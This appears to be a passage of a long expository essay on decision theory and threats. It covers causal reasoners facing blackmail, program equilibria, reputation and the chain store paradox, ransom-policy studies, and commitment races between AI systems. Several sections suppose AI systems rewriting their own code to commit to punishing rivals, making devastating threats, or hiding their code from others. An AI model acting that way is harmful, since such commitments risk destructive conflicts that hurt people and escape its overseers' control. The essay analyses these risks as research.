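A causal reasoner might also refuse because she could be the blackmailer's simulation of her, as one of Schwarz's readers suggested. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) develops this idea for problems like Newcomb's. If the agent is the predictor's simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the box that the real agent will face.

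The same thought changes the calculation in Retro Blackmail. Suppose that at step 2 the system gives probability $s$ to being the researcher's simulation, and that it would care about the real system's money even if it were. If its counterpart stays the same, becoming a refuser saves $100 million when it is the simulation and costs $50 million when it is real. The expected gain in millions is

$$100s-50(1-s)$$

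which is positive if $s$ is above one-third. If its counterpart becomes a refuser, doing the same saves $150 million when it is the simulation and makes no difference when it is real. So at even odds it should become a refuser. But this argument works only if the researcher runs a detailed simulation. If he merely notices that the original code follows CDT and reasons from there, the system has no simulation to mistake itself for.

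### Giving the agent pride

Schwarz would keep the decision rule and change what the agent wants. If a blackmail victim would rather bring the blackmailer down with her than submit, causal reasoning leads her to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone. Schwarz says he would build a causal reasoner that cares what happens to others if he wanted it to do well in a world like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

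The pride may have to be very strong. Suppose that giving in costs the victim $v$ in wounded pride on top of the payment $p$, and that the threatened harm is $H$. She pays if

$$p+v<H$$

In Mechanical Blackmail, she refuses a demand for $1,000 only if her pride is worth at least $999,000 to her. If it is worth $600,000, the blackmailer can still get almost $400,000. A responder in an ultimatum game needs much less pride to refuse an insulting offer, because refusing costs her only the small sum she was offered.

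The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as anger and guilt help people in this way, partly because they are hard to fake. Economists who study the evolution of preferences, including Werner Güth, who ran the ultimatum experiments, ask when such feelings could spread. In their models, agents act on their preferences, but their material success determines which preferences survive. Vengeful agents may do better than selfish ones if others can recognise them, because they then attract fewer threats. If nobody can recognise them, they get as many threats as everyone else and lose more from each one.

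Pride can deter threats even if others recognize it imperfectly. The researcher with the virus needs to be 60% sure of payment, so a display of pride deters him as long as fewer than 60% of those who display it would really pay. With an AI system, he would want more evidence of its values than its own statements, because a system without pride could make the same statements.

Unlike the woman who hired the assistant, a proud agent does not want to undo its pride when a threat arrives. But it also refuses unconditional committers, so it loses more money to them than a selfish agent would. Pride protects an agent in Retro Blackmail only if the agent's original code included pride. A system that cares only about money has no more reason to give itself pride at step 2 than to become a refuser in any other way.

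Threateners can change their preferences too. Arbital considers a player who makes himself actually like launching nuclear weapons, then says that asking for payment not to launch them isn't blackmail. By Schelling's definition, his threat has become a warning, and a proud target who refuses to pay will be attacked.

### Programs that can read each other

Agents that are computer programs can also make commitments that depend on each other's code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that reads the other program before it moves. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.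 It is fragile because adding a comment to one program stops both from cooperating.

A program called FairBot is more robust. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it betrays the other program. FairBot therefore never cooperates with a program that betrays it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

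Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but it is harder to see why. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both searches might seem likely to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them found a valid argument that both cooperate. Let $p$ be the statement that they both cooperate. If $p$ has a short enough proof, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes $p$ true. The programs' proof system can prove this link from "$p$ is provable" to "$p$ is true". By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove such a link for a statement can also prove the statement. Critch showed that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs of limited length, as long as the limit is high enough. It also works between different programs that follow FairBot's principle.

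When two FairBots run on separate computers, the answer one prints has no causal effect on the other's, so a causal reasoner choosing the printed answer would betray. Critch thought this showed that CDT was inadequate for such settings. DiGiovanni replies that a causal reasoner can choose which program to submit. Against FairBot, submitting another FairBot gets her 2, while submitting a program that always betrays gets her 1. The other program reads what she submits, so the difference is an ordinary causal effect of her choice. Once her program is running, she can no longer betray.

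These commitments work well in a prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer joint cooperation to joint betrayal and need only a way to rely on each other. In a dispute over terms, the two programs may make incompatible demands, in which case reading each other's code won't get them a deal. The baron and the countess could read each other's programs, and she still paid. A causal reasoner can resist a threat only if she shows the threatener, before he settles on his program, that hers will refuse.

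The other side must also be able to check that the code it has read is the code that will run, and that neither the agent nor its owner can replace it later. Critch points out that computer systems can easily read source code, but FairBot is only a few lines long. A neural network is mostly a very long list of numbers, and proving from those numbers how the network would respond to a threat is much harder. DiGiovanni adds that commitments to act against one's usual way of deciding are generally hard to make credible, so rivals may not believe an agent that says it is updateless. They might also need proof before they make their own commitments, which could leave the agent little time to produce it.

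## When can reputation take the place of a willingness to resist?

It is hard for an agent to prove that she has changed her decision procedure, but others can often see how she has behaved in the past. A causal reasoner who has not bound herself may still refuse to pay if her refusal will lead others to expect more refusals and so make fewer threats. CDT counts this benefit because her refusal causes it. Kokotajlo notes that even an agent who looks only at consequences won't give a schoolyard bully her lunch money if she thinks this will invite much more bullying.

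### How many threats make refusal worthwhile?

Suppose a target receives the same threat every year. Paying costs her $p$ and refusing costs her $H$, because the threatener has bound himself to do the harm. A loss next year matters to her $d$ times as much as the same loss now. This discount factor $d$ lies between 0 and 1, and it also allows for the chance that the threats will stop of their own accord. If she always pays, her total loss is

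$$p+dp+d^2p+\dots=\frac{p}{1-d}$$

If a single refusal would end the threats for good, she would lose $H$ once and nothing afterwards. She therefore refuses when

$$H<\frac{p}{1-d}$$

With a payment of 10 and a harm of 100, this requires $d$ to be above 0.9. If she cares about later losses as much as present ones, and $d$ is only the chance that another threat will follow, $1/(1-d)$ is the number of threats she can expect, including this one. So she refuses if she expects more than ten. In Mechanical Blackmail, where the harm is a thousand times the payment, she would have to expect more than a thousand to refuse.

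One refusal may not be enough. If each refusal ends the threats with probability $q$, the number of threats she must expect rises to

$$1+\frac{1}{q}\left(\frac{H}{p}-1\right)$$

In the example with 10 and 100, this is 19 threats if $q$ is one-half and 91 if it is one-tenth.

If the threatener knows her discount factor, he can also ask for less. She will pay any regular demand below $(1-d)H$, which is 5 if $d$ is 0.95 and the harm is 100. Discounted the same way, an endless series of such payments costs her $5/(1-0.95)=100$. The prospect of further threats therefore makes each payment smaller, but he still takes as much in total as he could have in a single encounter.

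### The chain store paradox

All of this assumes that refusing one threat changes what later threateners expect. In 1978 Reinhard Selten showed that it might not, using the example of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war.

| Competitor | Chain store | Competitor's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
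|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | No decision | 1 | 5 |
| Enters | Shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Enters | Starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

Entering the market corresponds to making a threat, sharing the market to paying, and starting a price war to refusing. The chain seems to do well by fighting early. If this deters the first 17 competitors and the chain shares with the last three, it gets 91, compared with 40 from always sharing. Even if ten of those 17 enter and it fights them all, it still gets 41.

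Backward induction leads to a different answer. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to deter, so it will share the market, and the competitor enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war can't change what the last competitor will do, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters. By this reasoning, a causal reasoner who will receive exactly 20 threats pays every time, and she would do the same with 1,000. Selten accepted the logic but expected well-informed people not to act on it.

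As well as a known last round, the argument needs everyone to know that sharing is better for the chain once a competitor has entered, to know that everyone else knows this, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the odd consequence that even if the chain has fought every previous competitor, the next one remains absolutely confident that the chain will share with him.

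### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave the competitors a reason to learn from the chain's past behavior by assuming a small probability that the chain prefers price wars, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. Suppose a competitor that enters gains 0.5 if the chain shares the market and loses 0.5 if the chain fights, and the probability that the chain is tough starts at one in 1,000.

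1. A competitor enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is no more than one-half.
2. A tough chain always fights. If the chain fights when the chance of a fight was one-half or less, the probability that it is tough at least doubles.
3. After nine doublings this probability is above one-half, and nobody else enters.

An ordinary chain can therefore scare off competitors by acting like a tough one, and doing so is worth the cost while many towns remain. Competitors foresee this and stay out from the beginning. Kreps and Wilson found that if competitors initially see a one-in-1,000 chance that the chain is tough, they stay out as long as more than ten towns are left. If the chance starts at one in ten, they stay out until only three are left. Towards the end, an ordinary chain that faces a competitor sometimes fights and sometimes gives way.

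Suppose a series of researchers with viruses can see the stock-market system's record but not its code. Each wants $100 million and would lose $150 million by releasing his virus, so he makes the threat only if he thinks the chance of refusal is at most 40%. Each refusal then multiplies the probability that researchers give to the system always refusing by at least 2.5. Starting from one in 1,000, this probability passes 40% after seven refusals, so the threats stop. Always refusing therefore costs the system at most $1.05 billion, however many researchers there are, while paying eleven of them would cost $1.1 billion.

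Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a general result of this kind in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and have seen all the earlier play. The opponents assign positive probability to her being a type that always plays the strategy she would most like to commit to. As her discount factor approaches 1, her lowest Nash equilibrium payoff approaches what she would get from that commitment.

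The result is for games in which both sides move at the same time. It needs changes when one side moves first, because opponents may then be unable to tell her strategies apart. If nobody threatens her, nobody learns whether she would have refused. This doesn't harm a target of threats, who wants to be left alone. It is worse for someone like the traveller in the desert, who can't build a reputation for paying drivers if no driver ever picks him up.

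Competitors can be deterred even if they know that the chain loses by fighting. In the version by Milgrom and Roberts, they suspect that it may be following a simple rule such as "always fight". Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the further point that deterrence can work even if every competitor knows that the chain is an ordinary one, provided they aren't sure that the others know. An agent whose code is public loses this protection too. If she faces a known number of threats, and everyone knows that everyone has read her code, Selten's argument applies to her in full.

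*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2025) covers the intermediate case of partial leaks, where everyone sees news about the chain's true type after each round. A longer future makes a reputation more valuable, but it also gives the news more time to reveal the chain's type. If the news is informative enough, a chain with a weak enough reputation can't deter the first competitor, however many rounds remain. Fighting is also never worthwhile in this model unless its cost $x$ is below $\delta v/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor and $v$ is the gain from each round without a challenger. For a target of threats, $x$ is $H-p$ and $v$ is $p$, which gives the same condition for refusing as before.

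### Chain stores in the laboratory

People do build reputations in experiments. In Jung, Kagel and Levin's *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994), monopolists faced a different competitor in each of eight rounds. Ordinary monopolists often fought all the early competitors, even when the experimenters had not created any tough monopolists for them to imitate, perhaps because participants already suspected that some people like to fight. But the data contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

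Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, varied the number of challengers each defender faced. Each defender at their Princeton laboratory had a one-in-three chance of being a type that gained by fighting. The others got 160 for giving way to a challenger and only 70 for fighting. Early on, defenders who faced four challengers were just as likely to fight as those who faced eight, even though they had less to gain from deterrence and so should have fought less.

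In Tingley and Walter's experiment, challengers who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge him than those who never had. But defenders fought too rarely early on, when a reputation was most valuable, and too often later. Tingley and Walter warn that students in a laboratory may not behave like the leaders of states.

### Do states that refuse ransoms suffer fewer kidnappings?

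The American and British governments refuse to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while several European governments are known to pay. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, studied three kinds of hostage-taking over time and found that, of the influences they measured, past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they gave in. Depending on the group, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

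*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the think tank New America, used a database of 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and reached the opposite conclusion. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. Kidnappers took 225 Americans, more than from any other country, along with 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq and Syria, and says kidnappers do not generally target particular nationalities.

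These totals are weak evidence against deterrence. They don't account for how many citizens of each country were in dangerous places, or for other reasons to seize Americans, so the American figure might have been even higher if the US government had paid. The studies of changes over time are more direct evidence, although a wave of kidnappings that follows a ransom could have other causes. If New America is right that kidnappers seize whoever is within reach, they are close to being unconditional committers, and one country's refusal to pay will do little to protect its citizens.

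The harm from refusing to pay ransoms is easier to see. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. If ransom policy explained the whole gap between the European and American figures, refusing to pay would have to prevent about three-quarters of kidnappings to leave fewer hostages unfreed. Undoing a 64% to 87% increase in kidnappings would prevent only 39% to 47% of them. This comparison is rough, because the two studies cover different groups of kidnappers, and jihadists had reasons besides money to kill Americans. It also leaves out what kidnappers do with the ransoms.

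France may have suffered much of the harm of refusing to pay ransoms without gaining a reputation for refusing. After a failed rescue in 2010, it decided to pay less often and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in the database came after that rescue attempt. But it still paid some ransoms, including to the Islamic State group in 2014.

### When the benefit goes to someone else

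A government can refuse a ransom in the hope of protecting its other citizens later, but private victims often have no such reason to refuse. Suppose the gang's ransomware will delete files worth $400 unless their owner pays $100. By the condition above, she should refuse if she expects more than four attacks and one refusal would end them. But a gang that attacks thousands of people won't notice one refusal, and most of the benefit of discouraging it would go to other owners, so a causal reasoner who cares only about her own files will pay.

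A legal ban on payments is one way around this problem, because it binds all the owners at once, whatever their individual reputations. The gang needed more than 30% of owners to pay, so a ban that brought the share below 30% would make the attacks unprofitable. But if many owners paid in secret, or the gang made enough money in countries without a ban, the attacks would continue and the owners who obeyed the law would lose their files.

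Secrecy weakens reputation in general, because a refusal that later threateners never hear about harms the target as much as a public one but doesn't deter them. The target would like people to know when she refuses but not when she gives in, so her unsupported claim that she has always refused is weak evidence.

Reputation also gives no reason to refuse when there is no later threat to deter, as in Schwarz's $1 blackmail case, or when the harm would destroy the target, because she could not then benefit from her reputation. Kokotajlo thinks that reputation outweighs other considerations in most ordinary encounters because the stakes are low, but that it may not when they are very high. He also suspects that its effect will be weaker among advanced AI systems.

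### Threateners have reputations too

A threatener who expects to make more threats has his own reason not to back down. Kreps and Wilson studied a monopolist and a single competitor who meet repeatedly, each unsure whether the other is tough. The result is like a game of chicken, where in each round a player who is only pretending to be tough usually holds out and occasionally gives in. Both may keep fighting even if, at the outset, fighting was almost certain to hurt them in the short run.

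Persistent opponents may also test a reputation more often. In the experiments in *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, people trying to build a reputation faced significantly more challenges from long-term opponents than from one-time opponents, even though in theory it should make no difference whether they face one known competitor many times or a series of different ones. A long-term opponent can use what he learns from a challenge in later rounds, while only others can use what a one-time opponent learns.

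In Levine and Fudenberg's result, reputation helps whichever side is long-lived. If a gang threatens a different victim every week, and each victim knows its record, the gang is the patient player. If its victims think it might be the kind of gang that always carries out its threats, it can get nearly as much as it would by binding itself to do so. A victim who meets the gang only once has no reputation of their own to counter this.

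Repetition can even make an empty threat credible. Take the first example of an empty threat, in which payment was worth 10 to the threatener and the harm would have cost him 5 and the target 50. Suppose that the same two people now meet again and again, with no known last round, and behave as follows:

- He demands 10 each time and does the harm whenever she refuses. She pays.
- If he ever fails to do the harm after a refusal, she never pays again and he never harms her again.

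After a refusal, he compares the 5 it would cost him to do the harm with the later payments he would lose by backing down. He does the harm if

$$5<\frac{10d}{1-d}$$

which is true when $d$ is above one-third. She has no reason to refuse, since refusing would cost her 50 instead of 10 and he would make the same demand next time. Her own patience doesn't help, because in this equilibrium a refusal doesn't end the threats.

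With the same payoffs and the same patience, there is another equilibrium in which she never pays and he never harms her. More generally, the folk theorem shows that if the players are patient enough and there is no known last round, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can force on him. A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, concludes for this reason that endless repetition does not satisfactorily resolve the chain store paradox. Milgrom and Roberts likewise found that with endless competitors, deterrence is easy to support as an equilibrium, but so are many other outcomes. A causal reasoner chooses her best response to what she expects the threatener to do, so if she expects him to come back after every refusal, she goes on paying.

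## Why would rivals race to commit against an AI known to reason causally?

Rivals who know that an AI system reasons causally can expect it to give way to any commitment it learns about in time to respond. Each rival therefore has a reason to commit before the AI does. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to commit first. This is a commitment race, in which each party gains by committing before the others, but all of them lose if their commitments are incompatible.

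Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that any agents who consider only consequences can get caught in such races because they are both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

Both sides would do better to learn more before binding themselves. Kokotajlo compares their position to the centipede game, in which two players alternate between turns, each choosing to take most of a growing pot or pass. Both gain if they keep passing, but each wants to take the pot one turn before the other does. Similarly, an agent that stops to think gives the others time to commit, so each commits sooner than would be best for everyone.

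His example is a pair of AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

Suppose two systems have ten units of a resource to divide, and the larger can use all ten but the smaller can use only five. The Nash solution gives them five each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the larger 6.67 and the smaller 3.33. If the larger has adopted Kalai–Smorodinsky and the smaller has adopted Nash, they demand 11.67 units between them. Each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

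### Being first is a matter of information

Which agent commits first depends on what the others have learned, not on clock time. As Kokotajlo describes it, each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) similarly defines the follower in a Stackelberg game as the player whose choice can depend on the leader's, without mentioning time.

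Suppose an AI system binds itself on Monday, and a rival that doesn't know this binds itself on Tuesday. Neither is first in the relevant sense, so their commitments may conflict. But if the AI works out on Monday that the rival is certain to commit on Tuesday, and changes its own plans to fit, the rival gets its way before it has even committed.

Thinking about a rival can harm a causal reasoner. Once it knows what the rival will do, it treats that as fixed and gives way, so it might do better not to know. A simple system may also beat a more intelligent one. If the intelligent system can predict the simple one's stubborn demand, and the simple one can't predict anything, only the intelligent system has a reason to adapt.

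### Committing blind

The chicken payoffs used earlier give a rough measure of the incentive to race. Suppose each driver has to decide before they meet whether to throw away the steering wheel, without knowing the other's choice. If only one commits, the other sees this and swerves, so the committed driver gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both commit, they crash and each gets 0. If neither commits, assume they can make an enforceable agreement to swerve, which gives them 3 each.

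A driver whose rival certainly won't commit gets 4 by committing and 3 otherwise. The payoffs are the same as in simultaneous chicken, so there is an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. In it, each commits one time in three, they crash one time in nine, and each expects about 2.67. Both would be better off if neither could commit, because each would then get 3.

*Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) finds a similar risk in games where players choose when to act. If the leader does better than the follower, both may act at the same moment, which the paper calls "the price of preemption".

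A worse crash makes racing less common in this equilibrium. If the crash payoff were −10 instead of 0, each driver would commit only one time in 13, and the chance of a crash would fall to about 0.6%. But the equilibrium assumes that each driver estimates the other's behaviour correctly. If each thought the other had only a 5% chance of committing, both would commit and crash. Agents are more likely to make such mistakes if they commit before learning much about each other, which is what a race encourages them to do.

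### What opacity is worth

Suppose one driver is an AI system and the other can read its code. If the AI reasons causally, the rival knows that it will swerve when it sees a commitment. But the rival may not know whether the AI will look for one before making its own. A causal reasoner that expects its rival to wait will commit, just as the rival would. The AI is sure to lose only if the rival can tell that it will look first, perhaps because its designers gave it no way to commit. The rival then commits and gets 4, while the AI gets 2, less than the 2.67 it could expect from the blind race.

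Let $y$ be the rival's probability that the AI would swerve after seeing a commitment. If the AI is sure to look first, committing is worth $4y$ to the rival and waiting is worth 3, so the rival commits only if $y$ is above three-quarters. (The threshold was two-thirds when a driver who didn't commit could expect only 2.67.) An AI that would swerve therefore gets 3 instead of 2 if it can keep $y$ below three-quarters. If there is also a 10% chance, in the rival's view, that the AI will commit without looking, the rival commits only if $y$ is above about 81%.

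Secrecy has drawbacks for the AI too. If it hides its code, it may also hide its commitments, and a commitment can't make a rival swerve if the rival can't see it. A system that would refuse to swerve has good reason to show that it would, so rivals may conclude that a system with secret code would give way.

The AI could instead avoid learning about its rival's commitments. In chicken, a driver who visibly puts on a blindfold gives the other driver no reason to throw away the steering wheel. But wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, and if both drivers wear one, they are back to choosing simultaneously.

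### When economists expect bargaining to break down

Schelling described bargaining as a struggle to commit, mostly through examples. Economists have since modeled when that struggle ends without a deal. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, each side makes a demand, and only that side knows how much it would lose by backing down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports Crawford's surprising result that when large losses from backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. This may be because a tough demand looks safe if the other side will probably be able to retreat. If both sides make such demands, occasionally neither will be able to retreat.

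Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a stronger conclusion in 2008. In their model, each side can try to commit at a small cost, and each attempt succeeds with probability $q$. If $q$ is below 1, the only outcome that survives the repeated elimination of inferior strategies is that both sides try to commit, and negotiations fail with probability $q^2$. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that this result depends on the parties being able to commit only before negotiations start.

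A simplified version shows why both sides try. Two parties have $10 to divide, and each can try to commit to taking all of it. If one attempt succeeds, that party gets the $10. If both succeed, neither gets anything, and if neither succeeds, they split the money equally. Leaving out the small cost of trying, each party expects the following:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of no deal if both try | Each party's expected gain if both try | Expected gain from staying flexible if the other tries |
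|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 25% | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

As long as attempts to commit can fail, trying is better than staying flexible, whatever the other side does. A causal reasoner would therefore try too, even though both sides would get 5 if neither did. If commitments always succeed, it gains nothing by trying against an opponent who is sure to try, so it would stay flexible if trying reduced its payoff even slightly. Ellingsen and Miettinen found three possible outcomes in that case: one side gets everything, the other side does, or conflict is highly likely.

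Breakdown is much less likely when commitments are weak. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides lose the power to commit, the outcome approaches a generalised Nash bargaining solution. Sides that can commit firmly may also reach a deal if backing down is a deliberate choice and everyone knows how much each side would lose by doing so. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) write in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that commitment in such models typically affects only who gets what.

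A moderate demand can help because it lowers the other side's cost of backing down. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), backing down costs more the further a party retreats. Suppose each dollar conceded costs $3, and both parties demand $6 out of $10. A party that backs down gets $4 but pays $6 for conceding $2, so it holds out. If the other side had demanded only $5, backing down would have brought $5 at a cost of $3, which is better than no deal.

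In Dutta's model the parties always agree eventually, and immediately if they are familiar with each other. As the penalty for conceding becomes very large, their agreement approaches a division proposed by the economist Ehud Kalai, which can differ from the Nash solution. AI systems that relied on different bargaining models could therefore commit to incompatible demands in good faith, as in Kokotajlo's example.

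The outcome also depends on whether the parties will bargain again. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) finds that parties who bargain only once never commit to anything less than the whole surplus. But if each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, there are equilibria in which patient parties lose almost nothing to conflict, provided that committing reduces their payoffs only slightly.

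Voting rules can also protect a group. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, every equilibrium is efficient if a majority can approve a deal, but there is always an inefficient equilibrium if approval has to be unanimous. A majority can presumably leave out a member who has committed to an excessive demand, while under unanimity every member has a veto.

### Who chooses to commit?

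Chlaß and Miettinen tested some of these ideas with a €12 ultimatum game in which the proposer gets €2 if there is no deal and the responder gets nothing. In one version, both can first commit to a minimum share. A selfish proposer has no reason to commit, because he can see the responder's minimum before he makes his offer and adapt to it. But if she expects him to stay flexible, she can commit to €10. He then offers her €10, since he gets €2 whether or not they agree. Staying flexible never hurts him once she has chosen, but it encourages her to demand more.

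In the experiment, responders instead committed to about half the money, or slightly more when only they could commit. Proposers also tended to commit to half, although in theory they had nothing to gain by committing. In the later rounds, participants in both versions with commitments lost almost nothing to failed deals, while those playing the ordinary ultimatum game still lost a significant amount. The opportunity to commit therefore made bargaining more efficient, perhaps because an equal split was obvious to both sides. The AI systems in Kokotajlo's example have no such shared standard.

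### Does it help to stop reasoning causally?

An updateless agent can refuse to adapt to a commitment even after learning about it. Kokotajlo notes that this gives agents who look only to consequences a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible. But becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so the race may move to an earlier stage.

DiGiovanni makes a related objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. If two updateless agents both ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are again playing simultaneous chicken, and they may start from different beliefs. Suppose each initially thinks the other has a 20% chance of going straight. Each then expects $4\times0.8=3.2$ from going straight and $3\times0.8+2\times0.2=2.8$ from swerving, so both adopt a policy of going straight and crash. A causal reasoner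 that had waited and seen the other's policy would have swerved.

Functional decision theory does help when the agents know they are exact copies. If each treats its own probability $p$ of going straight as the other's probability too, its expected payoff is $3-3p^2$, so both do best by always swerving. But rivals with different designs and histories have much less reason to think their choices will match.

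An updateless agent also has to fix its policy at some point. If it does so too early, it may overlook something important. If it waits, it may learn that a rival has already committed, and its best policy may then be to give in. Even if it ignores later observations, it must still decide how long to think before committing, since it might work out what a rival will do by reasoning alone.

*Open-minded updatelessness* deals with part of this problem by letting agents reconsider a policy when they become aware of new possibilities. In the example with ten units, the smaller system may never have thought of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When it learns about that solution, it could ask whether it would have allowed for it from the beginning. One critic objected that a commitment loses some of its value if it can be revoked. *Open-minded updatelessness* replies that the agent doesn't give up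 expected value in the relevant sense when it revises its policy this way.

DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent conflicts that arise only because an agent hadn't considered another fair division. It wouldn't help the two agents who each gave the other a 20% chance of going straight. They had already considered that possibility and thought it unlikely, so they learn of no new possibility from the crash.

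An agent can also add exceptions to a commitment in advance. For example, it might promise to retaliate against any demand above half unless the other side has used a different but reasonable standard. But thinking of the right exceptions takes time, and during that time the agent may realise that some rival will threaten it whatever it does, and make an exception for that rival too.

### Do sound agents reward early commitment?

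Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. Under his policy of graded refusal, nobody gains by demanding more than a fair share, no matter when they commit. He was also suspicious of any argument in which the agent with less computing power ends up with most of the money.

The same idea works in the chicken example. If a driver swerves slightly less than three-quarters of the time when she sees that her rival has committed, he expects less than 3 from committing, so he does better to wait. If he commits anyway without considering her policy, she expects about 1.5 instead of the 2 she would get by always swerving, and they crash about one time in four.

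Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would. Developers might deliberately build a system that follows a standard theory such as CDT, or a system might get caught in a race while it was still immature. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He had thought about the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory.

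Another critic pointed out that a rival could use Yudkowsky's method against him by checking which standard of fairness the other side uses and punishing it for using any standard but the rival's own. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse everything below $9 from an opponent who tried to win by being one step more sophisticated, which gives such opponents no reason to try. The critic replied that the side that refuses loses money too, and that an AI has a reason to be stubborn if it expects most others to predict it and adapt.

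A rival's incentive to commit depends on how many others it expects to give way. With the chicken payoffs, committing against someone who will look before choosing isn't worthwhile if more than one in four such opponents would refuse to swerve. Kokotajlo has since said he expects advanced AI systems to handle such conflicts at least as well as people do, partly because realistic agents will have learned defences against exploitation, though he still considers the risk serious.

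Threats that are harmful to carry out are fairly rare among people, but AIs may face fewer obstacles to making them. Kokotajlo argues that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and might find it easier than a person would to convince others that the commitment was real. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. He thinks we shouldn't count on any system foolish enough to join a race being too foolish to do much harm.

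### Could a superintelligence easily solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people) is more optimistic. It argues that capable agents have time to think before committing. They could still choose incompatible demands, so the paper also proposes a way for two sides to limit the damage.

Each side commits to a share of a pie without looking at the other's choice. Suppose both claim 51%. Each allows the other 49% and destroys anything above that. It also destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. These reductions lead to further reductions until each side has $x$, where

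$$x=49-0.5(51-x), \quad \text{so} \quad x=47$$

A small overlap therefore reduces each side's share only slightly. If both claim $50+e$ per cent and allow the other the rest, each gets $50-3e$ per cent. If both claim 60%, they get 20% each, and if both claim two-thirds or more, they get nothing. The extra punishment is meant to discourage excessive claims. Without it, a side that claimed 70% would still get 50% if the other had claimed half, and 70% if the other had claimed only 30%.

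The post's author soon became less certain of this solution and put its chance of working at 75%. One worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it before committing. Three days later, the author found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception under which it yields to any rival that became unyielding before that rival could have known about the exception. This helps the agent when it meets such rivals and doesn't encourage others to imitate them, but it means a rival can still win by committing in ignorance of the exception.

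In the discussion of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, another participant replied that refusal can still deter agents from becoming unyielding in the first place. If many agents exploit others' willingness to yield and hide how they became committed, others will start to suspect every committed agent and refuse. The author thought this might be right, since even a simple agent might anticipate part of a more complex agent's reasoning, but became less certain that races end fairly. The author now presents the proposal mainly as a way to keep a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster.

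## How do current AI systems respond to threats and hard bargaining?

A rival gains by committing first only if the AI it faces will give way. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which learn first from human writing and then from people's ratings and other rewards. Nobody programs a decision theory into them, so researchers have to test them to find out how they choose.

### Do language models favour causal decision theory?

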